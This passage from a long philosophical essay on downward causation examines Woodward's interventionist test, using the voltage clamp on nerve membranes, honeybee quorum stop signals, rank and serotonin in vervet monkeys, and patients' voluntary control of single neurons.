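Much of the disagreement between Mitchell and Sapolsky would therefore remain even if they accepted the same probabilities for every neuron in a person's brain. Mitchell could still argue that she was free because the outcome depended on her goals and reasons, while Sapolsky could argue that she was not, because she had not chosen the history that gave her those goals.

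### Physics without causes

The parts may not have causal influence either, at least at the level of fundamental physics. In 1912 Bertrand Russell argued that mature sciences have no use for causes. Many philosophers now hold a milder view, according to *Without microphysical causation, just anything cannot begin to exist just anywhere* (Linford, 2025). These Neo-Russellians think causes are real and help us decide what to do, but are not part of fundamental physics.

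Causation has a direction, which the laws of physics may lack. Throwing a rock can cause a window to break, but the breaking does not cause the throw. In a deterministic theory such as classical mechanics, however, the complete state at one time determines both earlier and later states.

Another reason is that we normally pick out a few nearby events as causes, while the laws connect whole regions of space. Suppose a swarm takes off an hour after its quorum forms. In relativity, anything within the distance light travels in an hour could affect the take-off, and that distance is about 1.1 billion kilometres, far enough to include Jupiter. The exact state of the scouts at the oak is therefore not strictly sufficient for the take-off, since the laws guarantee the take-off only given the state of this whole region.

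Others argue for removing causation from physics by appealing to quantum chance, or to the idea that objects in modern physics simply follow their natural motion. Critics can reply that we should instead change our idea of causation, perhaps by giving up its direction.

Kim's argument treats the physical base as the real cause, which leaves the higher-level state with no causal role. If the Neo-Russellians are right that there are no causes in fundamental physics, this argument needs revision, because the motions of particles cannot then exclude a quorum or a pain as a cause. Linford mentions that some philosophers, including Papineau, have used the Neo-Russellian view to solve the exclusion problem in this way.

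Rovelli shows how high-level causes could fit into such a world. He leans towards Russell's view but accepts that smoking causes cancer. "Smoking" refers to a huge number of microscopic states, many of which develop into states we call cancer, while otherwise similar states without smoking do not. A quorum at the oak can have this kind of difference-making influence on the swarm's flight.

The Russellian view does not support extra influence in the strong sense, because calling a brain's earlier state a cause, or declining to, does not change whether the ordinary laws give the right chances for what the brain does next.

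## The intervention test, worked through on the nerve membrane

Experimenters cannot follow every molecule in a brain, but they can change a property of a whole cell and see what its parts do. James Woodward, whose theory of causation Weslake used against the exclusion principle, bases a test for downward causation on such experiments. His main example is the membrane of a nerve cell, because physiologists found a way to set its voltage from outside.

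### What the test requires

In *Downward Causation and Levels*, Woodward says that *X* causes *Y* if some possible intervention on *X* would change *Y* in a regular way. If *X* is also at a higher level than *Y*, it is a downward cause of *Y*. For example, when someone stirs a tank of fluid, large eddies form and gradually pass their motion to smaller ones, until the motion turns into heat in eddies about a millimetre across.

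In this theory, causes and effects are variables, such as temperature or voltage. Membranes and channels are things, so Woodward thinks it makes no sense to say that a membrane causes its channels to do something. He agrees with Craver and Bechtel that a whole does not act on its own parts, but he thinks a variable describing the whole can affect a variable describing one of the parts.

To pass the test, changing *X* must change *Y*, and the effect must be the same, or have the same probability, however the value of *X* is realized. Total cholesterol fails the second condition if its two components have opposite effects on the heart.

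Woodward's other condition, independent fixability, requires that it be possible to set each variable to any of its values whatever values the others have. Saying "hello" loudly cannot cause someone to say "hello", because nobody can do the first without the second. A particle's position and momentum satisfy the condition, since any position can go with any momentum. A combination of values counts as possible if logic and mathematics allow it, even if the laws of nature rule it out.

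### When the details stop mattering

Woodward explains the condition about realizers through conditional irrelevance. Let *U* be a higher-level variable, *L* the lower-level variables that realize it, and *E* some effect. Changes in either *U* or *L* can change *E*. But *L* is irrelevant to *E* conditional on *U* if, once an intervention has fixed *U*, no further change in *L* that is compatible with this value of *U* changes *E*.

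The temperature of a gas is a good example. We would need about 10²³ numbers to specify the position and momentum of every molecule in a litre of air. But to a good approximation,

pressure = ⅔ × (number of molecules ÷ volume) × average kinetic energy,

and the temperature fixes the average kinetic energy. If one molecule gains exactly as much energy as another loses, the pressure stays the same. The molecules' energies therefore matter to the pressure, but once we have fixed the temperature and volume, it no longer matters how the molecules share the energy.

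Woodward sets aside exceptions, such as a gas whose molecules all happen to be heading for the same wall, because they are so rare. Irrelevance also depends on which effect we want to explain. We cannot work out how much heat it takes to warm a particular gas from its temperature and pressure alone, because that also depends on the quantum mechanics of its molecules.

Temperature can have effects on molecules too. Norton (2022), in *The Metaphysics of Causation*, points out that we can make water molecules more likely to escape from a dish by warming the water. He derives an approximate formula for the probability of escape, Pr, at absolute temperature *T*:

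log Pr = *a* − *b*/*T*,

where *a* and *b* are constants. With the measured heat of evaporation of water, this implies that molecules escape about 1.8 times as fast at 30 °C as at 20 °C. It does not matter whether we warm the water on a hotplate, in sunlight or by moving it to a warmer room.

Woodward concludes from conditional irrelevance only that we may explain the effect by the higher-level variable, because we lose nothing by doing so. He does not say that a complete molecular explanation would be worse if we had one. The test therefore does not require the whole to do anything beyond what the complete state of its parts does.

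### Setting the voltage from outside

The inside of a resting nerve cell is several tens of millivolts negative compared with the outside. Proteins called channels let particular ions through the membrane. A change in voltage opens or closes some of these channels, and the resulting flow of ions changes the voltage again. This loop produces the nerve impulse. Because the voltage and the channels change together, it is hard to tell from an ordinary impulse what affects what.

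Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley solved this problem with the voltage clamp. According to *The 70‐year search for the voltage‐sensing mechanism of ion channels*, they began the work in Plymouth in the summer of 1947, using the giant axon of the squid, a nerve fibre thick enough to hold an electrode. The clamp changes the voltage suddenly, then holds it constant. An amplifier compares the actual voltage with the chosen one and supplies whatever current cancels the difference. The voltage still influences whether the channels open or close, but the ions that flow through them can no longer change the voltage.

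The current from the amplifier also shows how easily ions are crossing the membrane. Hodgkin and Huxley used such measurements to write equations for the membrane's conductance to each kind of ion. *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist* points out that their 1952 papers never mention ion channels. According to *The Long Journey from Animal Electricity to the Discovery of Ion Channels*, Hodgkin and Huxley did assume that the electric field moved charged particles within the membrane, and that several of these particles had to be in the right position before ions could pass.

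For potassium they used four such particles. If *n* is the probability that any one of them is in the right position, all four are with probability *n*⁴, and the conductance is

*g* = 36*n*⁴ millisiemens per square centimetre (mS/cm²),

where 36 is the conductance with every channel open. Let *v* be the depolarization, meaning the number of millivolts by which the inside has become less negative than at rest. Particles move into position at a rate α and out of it at a rate β, both per millisecond. The 1952 equations for an axon at about 6 °C give these rates as

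α = 0.01(10 − *v*) / (*e*^((10 − *v*)/10) − 1) and β = 0.125*e*^(−*v*/80).

If the clamp holds the voltage constant for long enough, *n* settles at α/(α + β).

| Depolarization | α | β | Steady *n* | *n*⁴ | Steady conductance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 mV | 0.058 | 0.125 | 0.318 | 0.010 | 0.37 mS/cm² |
| 50 mV | 0.407 | 0.067 | 0.859 | 0.544 | 19.6 mS/cm² |

A depolarization of 50 millivolts thus raises the share of open potassium channels from about 1% to 54% and multiplies the conductance by about 53. The increase takes several milliseconds. *CellExcite* gives the model's general rule that each such probability approaches its steady value at a speed that depends on the voltage. For a step from rest to 50 millivolts, the potassium conductance is only about 2.7 mS/cm² after one millisecond, but about 19 after ten. The channels respond after the voltage changes, so this is not the simultaneous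 circular causation that Kim objected to.

An experimenter can also fix the voltage and the conductance independently of each other. While the clamp holds the voltage at 50 millivolts, a drug that blocks potassium channels can reduce the conductance to almost nothing. The clamp can change the voltage whether or not the drug is present.

The clamp sets the voltage in a real axon, whereas the interventions used to calculate effective information are purely mathematical. The clamp could therefore reveal whether the voltage influences the channels or is only correlated with their behavior.

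*Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms* (2015) proposes to explain relations between levels through "fat-handed" interventions, which change more than one variable directly. On this view, someone could object that the clamp changes a whole and its parts together, and that this is not causation. The objection fits the voltage and the charges that realize it, because changing one is also changing the other, but it does not fit the voltage and the potassium conductance, which takes several milliseconds to adjust after the voltage changes.

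### A heart cell that stops beating

The physiologist Denis Noble uses a similar loop to argue that no level of a living system is causally privileged. *The principles of systems biology* (Noble and Bourret, 2026) describes a computer model of a cell from the heart's natural pacemaker. Ions flowing through the cell's channels change its voltage, which in turn changes the channels, and both vary in a regular rhythm. Holding the voltage constant in the model stops the rhythm of the channel currents.

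This shows that the channels need the changing voltage to keep their rhythm, so the cell's rhythm is not the sum of rhythms that each channel has on its own. The voltage also needs the channels, since it would settle at a fixed value if we kept every channel's conductance constant. The model is therefore good evidence that the rhythm comes from the whole loop. Noble could accept this, since he does not claim that the higher level is privileged either.

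Noble and Bourret go further and argue that downward causation is mathematically necessary, because equations for the parts have no definite solution until we add initial and boundary conditions, some of which come from the higher level. The equations do need such conditions, but so do the equations for a ball on Galileo's slope, so this shows nothing special about organisms. While the cell is beating, the model calculates the cell's voltage at each step from the currents, so the voltage isn't even a fixed condition.

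In an earlier paper, *Biological Relativity Requires Circular Causality but Not Symmetry of Causation* (2019), Noble, Tasaki and colleagues clarify what the higher level changes. They discuss an athlete whose decision to train changes his muscles. They say his decision "doesn't alter the laws of molecular behavior" but changes the solution to the equations for those laws. On this account, the decision makes a difference to the molecules but has no extra influence in the strong sense.

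### Whether anyone can change only the voltage

The philosopher Michael Baumgartner turned Woodward's theory against downward causation. Baumgartner, in *Interventionist Causal Exclusion and Non-reductive Physicalism*, argues that the theory prevents any supervening property from affecting what its base affects, and that this argument needs weaker premises than Kim's. He is mainly concerned with minds, but we can apply the argument to the membrane if we suppose that its voltage is distinct from the arrangement of charges on which it supervenes:

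1. The arrangement of charges is a cause of the potassium conductance.
2. The charges do not cause the voltage, since supervenience is not causation. Their influence on the conductance therefore does not pass through the voltage.
3. Under Woodward's original definition, from 2003, an intervention on the voltage must be independent of every cause of the conductance that does not act through the voltage.
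4. Nobody can change the voltage without changing the arrangement of charges.

It follows that no intervention on the voltage is possible, and so that the voltage does not affect the conductance.

The argument is valid, but the same reasoning would imply that temperature cannot affect evaporation, because nobody can warm water while leaving the motion of its molecules unchanged. This is a good reason to change the definition rather than accept the conclusion. However, it is not enough to leave the charges out of the model and consider only the voltage and the conductance. Baumgartner points out in *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible* that a definition that ignored every cause missing from the model could not distinguish causes from mere correlations. Under such a definition, a falling barometer could count as a cause of storms.

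Woodward took a different approach in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* (2011), amending the definition of an intervention. As Baumgartner reconstructs it, the new definition allows an intervention on a variable to change the variable's supervenience base too, and we do not have to hold that base fixed when we look for an effect, as in Weslake's reply to Kim. We must still control for ordinary common causes. Woodward defended this approach again in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems* (2022).

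Medical research seems to support the amendment. Researchers testing whether a drug cures a disease do not try to give patients the drug while holding its chemistry fixed. Baumgartner replies that these researchers assume that the drug's visible properties reduce to its chemical ones. They expect to find one process that they can describe in more or less detail. Someone who thinks that pain is distinct from its neural base and has causal powers of its own cannot make this assumption. For them, the neural base might cause every effect that the pain appears to cause.

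This reply shows that the medical example cannot support the stronger view of the mind. Physiologists can still use the clamp to study channels, since they do not think that voltage has powers that the charges lack.

### Two diagrams that predict the same experiments

Baumgartner's main complaint about the amended definition is that it makes claims of downward causation impossible to support empirically. Suppose one diagram of the membrane has arrows to the conductance from both the voltage and the charges, while another has an arrow only from the charges. Their predictions would differ only if we could change the voltage while holding the charges fixed, which is impossible. The two diagrams therefore predict the same result for every experiment anyone could do, yet the amended definition always favours the one with two arrows.

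According to Baumgartner, this preference could be a claim that no supervening property merely accompanies its base without causing anything, in which case the definition simply assumes that epiphenomenalism is false. It could also be a convention about how to draw causal diagrams. That would be harmless, but someone could just as well adopt the convention of drawing as few arrows as possible, which would always leave out the arrow from the higher level. Baumgartner reports that Woodward thinks it is a mistake to ask which diagram is true, because for Woodward diagrams differ causally only if they differ about what interventions would do.

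The definition also gives the higher level very little independence. If a decision supervenes on one brain state, which causes a second brain state and then a movement, the decision directly causes only the second brain state. After that, its influence follows the same path as its base's influence.

Baumgartner is right that no experiment can show that a higher-level variable such as the voltage has its own causal power in addition to that of the charges. But an experiment can still show that a variable fails Woodward's test. By that standard, the voltage would not have been a downward cause of the potassium conductance if the conductance had stayed the same when Hodgkin and Huxley changed the voltage, or if different arrangements of charges with the same voltage had produced quite different effects.

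*Higher-Level, Downward and Specific Causation* responds to the complaint by comparing how well causes at different levels match an effect. A higher-level cause may be more proportional to its effect if the lower-level cause includes details the effect does not need. For example, a channel might open at 50 millivolts under any of countless arrangements of charge, so the exact arrangement would be too specific. We can investigate which details matter, so the reason for mentioning the voltage is empirical.

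Proportionality does not exclude the charges as causes, however. Malaterre argues in *Making Sense of Downward Causation in Manipulationism* that every true claim of downward causation has a true counterpart at the lower level. We can describe the charges as being in one of the arrangements that give 50 millivolts, without specifying which. This description contains no unnecessary detail, and changing whether it is true changes the conductance in the same way as changing the voltage. Proportionality therefore favours a less detailed description of the cause, but that description can still be about the parts.

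### Properties defined by their effects

Some higher-level properties may fail Woodward's test even under the amended definition. Rellihan (2024) argues in *Functionalism, interventionism, and higher-order causation* that functional properties fail it. We define these properties by what they do, as Kim did with genes. If pain is a functional property, being in pain means being in some state that injury causes and that causes wincing and withdrawal.

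Independent fixability is then a problem because pain is defined partly by its effects. A nerve state may be quite distinct from the withdrawal it causes, but it counts as pain only if it is connected to withdrawal in the right way. The pain therefore seems not to be distinct enough from the withdrawal to cause it.

The condition about realizers also causes trouble. Suppose a surgeon cuts the connection between the nerve state and wincing but leaves the connection to withdrawal. On a strict reading of the definition, the patient is no longer in pain, but the nerve state can still make her pull her hand away. Conditional irrelevance therefore fails, because whether the nerve state occurs still matters to the withdrawal even once we have fixed that there is no pain.

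A functionalist could reply that pain only tends to cause wincing and withdrawal. Woodward makes a similar point about desire. Someone can want a beer without drinking one, or drink one only out of politeness, so the desire and the drinking are independently fixable even if we understand the desire partly through the behaviour it tends to produce. This reply weakens the first objection but less clearly answers the second, because a looser definition may still allow states that do not count as pain to have the same effect.

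Rellihan thinks the objection applies only to functional properties. It does not apply to voltage, because physicists do not define voltage as whatever opens potassium channels. It also does not apply to a quorum of bees at the oak, if we define the quorum by how many scouts are there rather than by what the swarm does next. The objection matters most for minds, where functional definitions are popular.

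### What the channels respond to

Woodward says that voltage is a feature of the whole membrane, while Noble and Bourret compare it to temperature because no single molecule has it. But voltage is also an ordinary physical quantity that depends on how charges are distributed on the membrane's two sides. Moving only about 3,000 elementary charges across a square micrometre of membrane changes its voltage by 50 millivolts. The charges on the two sides produce an electric field that pushes on the charged parts of each channel.

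Malaterre uses electromagnetic fields as an example of something that belongs to no particular level. A field can accelerate a single electron or turn the needle of a compass. He therefore thinks it makes little sense to call a field's effects downward causation. If he is right, Hodgkin and Huxley found that a field affects proteins, which is not obviously a whole affecting its parts.

Changing the calcium concentration can separate the field from the voltage. In 1957 Bernhard Frankenhaeuser and Hodgkin reported that reducing the calcium around a squid axon to a fifth had much the same effect on its conductances as a depolarization of 10 to 15 millivolts. The usual explanation is that calcium ions at the outer surface change the field inside the membrane, even if the voltage between the solutions on either side stays the same. According to the 1952 equations, a true depolarization of 10 millivolts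 would raise the steady potassium conductance about fivefold, from 0.37 to 1.84 mS/cm².

The same voltage can therefore have different effects when different arrangements of charge realize it. Woodward can accept this, because he requires a uniform effect only over some range of circumstances, and the calcium around a living axon normally varies little. But the experiment suggests that a channel responds to its local electric field, and that the membrane voltage is usually a good guide to this field. The voltage seems to have the kind of mediated effect Craver and Bechtel described, with charges acting on a channel through ordinary electrical forces.

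The membrane is therefore a better example of how to run the test than of what a higher-level cause is like. Malaterre's doubt about fields does not apply to a swarm's quorum or a person's decision, because neither is a quantity in the basic equations of physics. But nobody has a way to fix a decision as cleanly as the voltage clamp fixes voltage.

The clamp provides strong evidence that voltage has difference-making influence on the channels. It provides no evidence of extra influence in the strong sense, because ordinary electrical forces can account for what the channels do. Biochemists have put purified potassium channels into artificial membranes, outside any cell, and the channels still open and close as the voltage changes. The clamp also doesn't explain why squid have such channels. To explain that, we would need to know how earlier squid with different channels fared.

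Norton thinks that whether downward causation occurs is not a factual matter, because it depends entirely on how we define causation. He is right that the definition settles whether we call an effect downward causation. But whichever definition we choose, the potassium conductance rises when we depolarize the membrane, and the calcium outside the cell can change the conductance at the same voltage.

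## Experiments on choices made by swarms, monkeys and people

Researchers cannot hold a decision fixed, but they can offer a swarm a second nest box, remove the leading male from a group of monkeys, or ask someone to think about Marilyn Monroe. They can then record what single bees or neurons do, or measure changes in a monkey's blood.

### Stop signals before and after a quorum

Scouts in a honeybee swarm dance for their own site and interrupt other scouts' dances. To interrupt a dance, a scout butts her head against the dancer and vibrates for about a fifth of a second. One such stop signal seldom has an immediate effect, but a dancer who receives several becomes more likely to stop.

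Seeley, Visscher and colleagues (2012), in *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms*, filmed 40 dancers on two swarms. Of these, 23 received a total of 109 stop signals and stopped dancing an average of 36 seconds after the signals began. In another 109 dances on three more swarms, the signals came mostly in the last few circuits, even when the dance was long. The biologists infer that the signals ended the dances. That is likely, but they delivered no signals themselves, so scouts may instead tend to signal dancers who are about to stop anyway.

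They then took two swarms, one at a time, to an island with no natural cavities and gave each a choice of two identical nest boxes. They painted scouts pink or yellow according to which box they visited, and noted who signalled to whom. They treated the start of piping, the sound scouts make to get the resting bees to warm up, as the sign that one box had reached its quorum.

| Stop signals to dancers | From scouts for the other box | From scouts for the same box |
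|---|---|---|
| Before piping began | 213 | 24 |
| After piping began | 185 | 210 |

Before the quorum, 90% of the signals came from scouts for the rival box. Afterwards 47% did, roughly what we would expect if scouts signalled to any dancer they met. The signals then stopped recruitment for both boxes, which probably helps gather the scouts on the cluster before the flight.

Two other swarms had only one box to consider. Before piping began, 26% of their dancers received stop signals, compared with 66% when there were two boxes. After piping began, the figures were 86% with one box and 77% with two. A rival site therefore greatly increased the share of dancers that received stop signals before the decision, but not after it.

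The researchers chose how many boxes a swarm had but not when it reached a quorum, so the change in the scouts' behaviour at that point could in principle have come from something else that changed during the process. Seeley and Visscher had already dealt with this problem for piping and take-off. In an experiment published in 2004, they put five identical boxes close together, so that the scouts spread out among them and fewer met at any one entrance. Piping and take-off came much later than with a single box.

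This is the closest anyone has come to a voltage clamp for a swarm, and it supports the claim that the quorum makes a difference. When the place as a whole had plenty of support but each box had only a small crowd, the scouts behaved as if there was no quorum yet. They seem to respond to the crowd at one entrance, much as a channel responds to the electric field around it and not to the voltage of the entire membrane.

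Ants of the genus *Temnothorax* also change their behaviour at a threshold. According to *Minimal Organizational Requirements for the Ascription of Animal Personality to Social Groups*, scouts at first lead nestmates slowly to a new site one by one, but once enough scouts are recruiting for the site, they carry nestmates there instead.

### How stop signals break a tie

Two identical boxes could leave a swarm stuck, with half its scouts on each side. The equation for the colony's choice in *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism* lets us work out when this happens. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be the shares of bees committed to two equally good sites, and *x*ᵤ the share committed to neither. As before, γ is the rate of discovery, α of giving up, ρ of recruitment and β of stop signalling. Each site loses β*x*₁*x*₂ to signals from the other, so if we subtract one site's equation from the other's, the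 stop signals cancel out:

d(*x*₁ − *x*₂)/d*t* = (ρ*x*ᵤ − α)(*x*₁ − *x*₂).

A small lead therefore grows only if ρ*x*ᵤ is greater than α, which means that committed bees win recruits faster than they give up. They can do this only if there are enough uncommitted bees to recruit. Stop signals supply them, because they take equal numbers of bees from both sides, and the side with the lead then recruits more of those bees. Solving for the point at which a tie becomes unstable gives

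β = 4αγρ/(ρ − α)².

With invented hourly rates of α = 0.2, γ = 0.1 and ρ = 1, the critical value of β is 0.125. If scouts signal less than this, the swarm returns to a tie after any small disturbance, but if they signal more, any small lead grows until one site is well ahead.

Seeley and colleagues found the same kind of threshold in a model they derived from rules for individual bees. When they assumed instead that scouts give stop signals to dancers regardless of which site the dancers advertise, the choice between two equal sites always ended in deadlock.

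In this model, the swarm's overall support for the maple affects each scout who dances for the oak only through her meetings with other bees. The more bees favour the maple, the more often she meets one who butts her. The colony's size also seems to affect bees only indirectly. According to *Responsiveness to inhibitory signals changes as a function of colony size*, it alters how they respond to stop signals. But no bee can count the colony, and each makes contact with only a few others in a given time, so its size must affect her through something she encounters directly, such as how often she meets other bees.

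### Rank and serotonin in vervet monkeys

In a group of captive vervet monkeys, the dominant male has about twice as much serotonin in his blood as the other males. In *Social and Environmental Influences on Blood Serotonin Concentrations in Monkeys*, Raleigh, McGuire and colleagues (1984) asked whether males with high serotonin become dominant or being dominant raises a male's serotonin. A male's serotonin hardly changed while ranks were stable. In 33 males from ten groups, every sample was within 12% of that animal's average.

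The researchers then removed the dominant male from each of nine groups for 60 to 70 days, and one of the two remaining males took over. They put the removed males together in threes with unfamiliar females, so that most of these males lost their rank. They then returned every male to his original group. The old leader regained his position in eight groups, and the researchers analysed only those eight.

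| Males | Before | During removal | After return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 who became dominant for a time | 654 | 1,059 | 617 |
| 8 who stayed subordinate | 608 | 593 | 588 |
| 5 former leaders who became subordinate | 1,019 | 598 | 1,010 |
| 3 former leaders who stayed dominant | 980 | 999 | 956 |

*Average blood serotonin, in nanograms per millilitre.*

Serotonin levels changed in the males whose rank changed but not in the others, although all the former leaders went through the same removal. This is hard to explain unless rank affects serotonin.

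Rank is a relation between a male and the rest of his group, so this looks like a group changing the chemistry of one of its members. A smaller experiment helps show how this happens. The researchers put three dominant males in separate cages behind one-way mirrors for 16 days. Each male could see his group and kept threatening the other monkeys, but they could not see him and did not respond. The males' serotonin fell by about 40%, then recovered when they returned and resumed their positions. In another test, four dominant males each lived with females and no other males. These males watched for outside threats as often as before, but their average serotonin fell from 998 to 606.

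Raleigh and colleagues conclude that high serotonin probably depends both on threatening other males and on seeing them submit. Three animals is a very small sample, and being caged alone may itself have effects, although seven subordinate males showed no change when isolated. If the conclusion is right, rank influences a male through what he sees other males do. His eyes and brain then affect the serotonin in his blood by a bodily route that the researchers did not identify, though they suspected a difference in how the body converts the amino acid tryptophan into serotonin.

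Serotonin also affects rank. *Serotonergic mechanisms promote dominance acquisition in adult male vervet monkeys* (1991) describes an experiment on 12 groups of three males each. The researchers removed the dominant male from each group and picked one of the other two at random to treat. They gave him a drug that increases serotonin activity in one period and a drug that reduces it in another, with the order varying between groups. The treated male became dominant in all 12 groups with the first kind of drug, and the untreated male became dominant in all 12 with the second. If each contest had been a coin toss, this would happen about once in 17 million experiments.

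According to *The Neural Circuit Architecture of Social Hierarchy in Rodents and Primates*, male monkeys on fluoxetine, a drug that raises serotonin activity, were less aggressive and friendlier, and probably rose in rank because they handled their companions better. The drug affects rank indirectly, since the change in a monkey's chemistry alters his behaviour, which alters how the others treat him.

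The two experiments do not establish a loop like the one between voltage and channels, with rank raising serotonin and serotonin securing rank. The 1984 study measured serotonin in blood, where platelets store it, while the drugs presumably change behaviour by acting on the brain. Raleigh and colleagues warned that blood and brain serotonin do not always change together. A later study, cited in *Sex influences the effects of social status on socioemotional behavior*, found that subordinate female rhesus monkeys had less of one serotonin receptor available in two brain regions than dominant females had. This makes a loop more plausible, though it does not show whether the difference in rank or the difference in receptors came first.

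### Attending to one of two pictures

People can change the firing of single neurons in their own brains by deciding what to think about. Cerf and colleagues (2010), in *On-line, voluntary control of human temporal lobe neurons*, showed this in 12 patients with severe epilepsy, whose surgeons had implanted electrodes to find out where their seizures began. The researchers recorded neurons in the medial temporal lobe, a region involved in memory. According to Abbott, in *'Marilyn Monroe' neuron aids mind control*, they showed each patient 110 familiar pictures and looked for neurons that reliably responded to only one of them.

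They then superimposed two of these pictures, each half faded, and told the patient which one to bring out. For up to ten seconds, a computer compared how fast the neurons for the two pictures were firing. It faded the picture whose neuron was firing more slowly and made the other clearer. Patients made the target completely visible in about 70% of trials, often on the first attempt. They raised the firing rate of some neurons while lowering that of others. UCLA Health's *Mind over matter* adds that neurons for other people and concepts were not affected.

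Without the feedback on the screen, the success rate fell below a third. This control is important because hearing or reading Monroe's name in the instructions might excite a Monroe neuron without any effort by the patient. If that were the whole explanation, the feedback should not have mattered so much.

But some of the patients' success may come from the feedback itself, because when the Monroe neuron fires faster, the picture of Monroe gets clearer, which makes the neuron fire faster still. The feedback can't explain all of their success, because on its own it would strengthen whichever picture happened to get ahead, and that would be the target no more than about half the time. The patients' intentions must also have influenced which picture became clearer.

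Some patients concentrated on the target picture and others on getting rid of the distracting one, and both methods worked. This is some evidence that the result depended more on which picture a patient meant to bring out than on how the patient did it, as Woodward's test requires.

Christof Koch, one of the researchers, explained the result in terms of parts of the brain. According to Caltech's *Controlling Individual Cortical Nerve Cells by Human Thought*, the cells that store the instruction excite the neurons for one person and suppress those for the other. Nobody recorded the cells that store the instruction during the experiment, so their role is a reasonable guess.

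### Learning to control an arbitrary neuron

Someone could object that the firing of a Monroe neuron is part of thinking about Monroe. The thought would then not cause the firing, just as Hal's playing tennis does not cause the nerve signals that make up his playing.

Patel, Katz and colleagues (2021), in *Volitional control of individual neurons in the human brain*, avoided this problem by choosing neurons without regard to what they responded to. They recorded 11 epilepsy patients in 17 sessions. In each session, the firing of one neuron moved a red square up and down a screen, and the patient had to hold the square above a line for half a second. Nobody told the patients how to do this. Wanting the square to rise does not consist of activity in a neuron that an experimenter has just picked, so a change in that neuron's firing is more plausibly an effect of the wanting than part of it.

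In 10 of the 17 sessions, the neuron's average or peak firing rate rose significantly over the trials. We would expect perhaps one such session by chance. In the successful sessions, the chosen neuron also became less correlated with its neighbours, which suggests more specific control than a general increase in alertness, which could also raise a neuron's firing. The other seven sessions showed no clear improvement, so this kind of control is not automatic.

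Animals can also learn to control their own brain activity. Eberhard Fetz trained monkeys to control single neurons in 1969, and *Closed-loop fMRI at the mesoscopic scale of columns and layers* describes a later experiment in which a monkey learned to control two neurons separately. In *Closed-loop modulation of remote hippocampal representations with neurofeedback*, Coulter, Gillespie and colleagues (2025) studied place cells, neurons that mostly indicate where an animal is. They rewarded rats when these cells represented a chosen location away from the animal, and the rats learned to produce that activity without going there. In *Real-time closed-loop feedback system for mouse mesoscale cortical signal and movement control*, mice learned to control signals from the surface of the brain and succeeded more than 70% of the time by the tenth session. Their success dropped sharply when the researchers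 changed the rule on day 11, but they then learned the new rule.

In all these cases, the goal influences the neuron partly through a path outside the animal. When the neuron fires, a computer turns its activity into a picture, a sound or a reward, which the animal's senses relay to the rest of its brain. Activity that brings success then becomes more common, as in other trial-and-error learning, and the experimenters' rule determines what counts as success.

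Researchers have also started to identify links inside the brain. In *The Secondary Motor Cortex-External Globus Pallidus Pathway Regulates Auditory Feedback*, researchers suppressed neurons deep in the brains of mice that receive signals from the motor cortex. This impaired the mice's control of their own brain activity. Suppression during the sound that gave feedback seemed to interfere with the mice's ability to hold back a response, but suppression during an earlier cue did not. If an animal's control of its neurons is impaired when one set of cells is silent, the control depends on those cells, though other factors may also contribute.

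### Two readings of the same results

In a passage that Woodward quotes, Ellis says that we have demonstrated top-down causation whenever changing a higher-level variable reliably changes lower-level ones. Rank clearly meets this standard. So does a patient's choice of picture, if we accept that the instruction changed the choice. The quorum comes close, since spreading out the scouts delayed the piping.

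Woodward suspects that a higher-level cause must also be coherent enough for us to set or measure it by higher-level means, though he does not know how to state this precisely. The experiments seem to meet this condition too. Raleigh and colleagues changed a monkey's rank by removing another monkey, without knowing anything about the first monkey's platelets. Cerf and colleagues changed what a patient was thinking about by asking the patient to think about something else.

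Others interpret similar results as only components responding to one another. *Hive Minded* reports that stop signals reduced honeybees' dancing for food, and that the bees who gave them probably did not know the food's quality had changed. It concludes that the colony organises itself but that "simple feedback mechanisms" govern it. Koch interprets the Monroe neuron similarly, and Craver and Bechtel would describe each case as a mechanistically mediated effect.

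The second reading fits the known steps better. A scout responds to bees she meets, a monkey to the males in front of him, and a neuron to signals from other cells. No known step requires the whole to act as well. But this does not refute Ellis's claim as he states it, because a change in the whole can reliably change the parts even if it does so only through other parts. The readings conflict only if the whole is supposed to have extra influence in the strong sense, and these experiments give no reason to think it does.

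### What would have to be measured

To test for extra influence, researchers would have to change the state of the whole while keeping everything that reaches a particular part the same. Let *q* be the part's own state, *i* everything that reaches it from outside, *W* the state of the whole, and *r* what the part does next. If the parts act only on one another, then

P(*r* | *q*, *i* and *W*) = P(*r* | *q* and *i*).

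None of these experiments can test this, because each changes *W* and *i* together. When a male becomes dominant, the other males start submitting to him. When a patient switches from one picture to another, different signals reach the Monroe neuron. Larger samples or better electrodes would make the results more precise but wouldn't separate *W* from *i*.

*Tuning pathological brain oscillations with neurofeedback* proposes to measure the precision of patients' control. Patients with a grid of 64 electrodes would try to control whichever one the researchers picked at random. A patient who always succeeded would convey 6 bits per trial, since 2⁶ is 64. This would be impressive, but people who believe in feedback among components could expect it as readily as people who believe in downward causation.

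Timing does not settle the question either. Noel, Bockbrader and colleagues (2025), in *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex*, studied movements a person made through a brain–machine interface and found that motor cortex responses coincided with the moment the person felt the intention to move. This is what we would expect if the neurons are part of what realizes the intention, but it is also compatible with the intention acting on them after a delay too short to detect.

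A better experiment would separate the signals of rank from rank itself. Researchers could show a caged male vervet a convincing film of other males submitting to him after his group had accepted a new leader. If his serotonin stayed high, it would depend on what he saw and not on his actual rank. The one-way mirror experiment came close to the opposite test, in which a male keeps his rank but stops receiving the signals. Those three males went straight back to the top when they returned, so they had arguably kept their rank all along, yet their serotonin fell when the other males stopped responding.

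The equivalent for a neuron would be to record every current that enters it while a patient thinks about Monroe, then feed it the same currents while the patient thinks about someone else. Part of this is possible outside the body. In 1995 Zachary Mainen and Terrence Sejnowski repeatedly injected the same fluctuating current into neurons in slices of rat cortex, and the neurons fired at nearly the same moments each time, often to within a millisecond. But a neuron in a living brain receives signals at thousands of synapses, and the electrodes in these patients detect only its firing.

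If the neuron behaved differently despite identical currents, the researchers would first have to look for a cause they had missed, such as a chemical that had reached the neuron or a change inside it. The difference would be evidence that the patient's overall state had extra influence only if they found no such cause. If the neuron fired the same way both times, that would count against such influence on it. Woodward could still call the patient's choice a downward cause, because outside the experiment a different choice would have sent the neuron different currents.

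## Selection between groups in theory, in breeding experiments and in the wild

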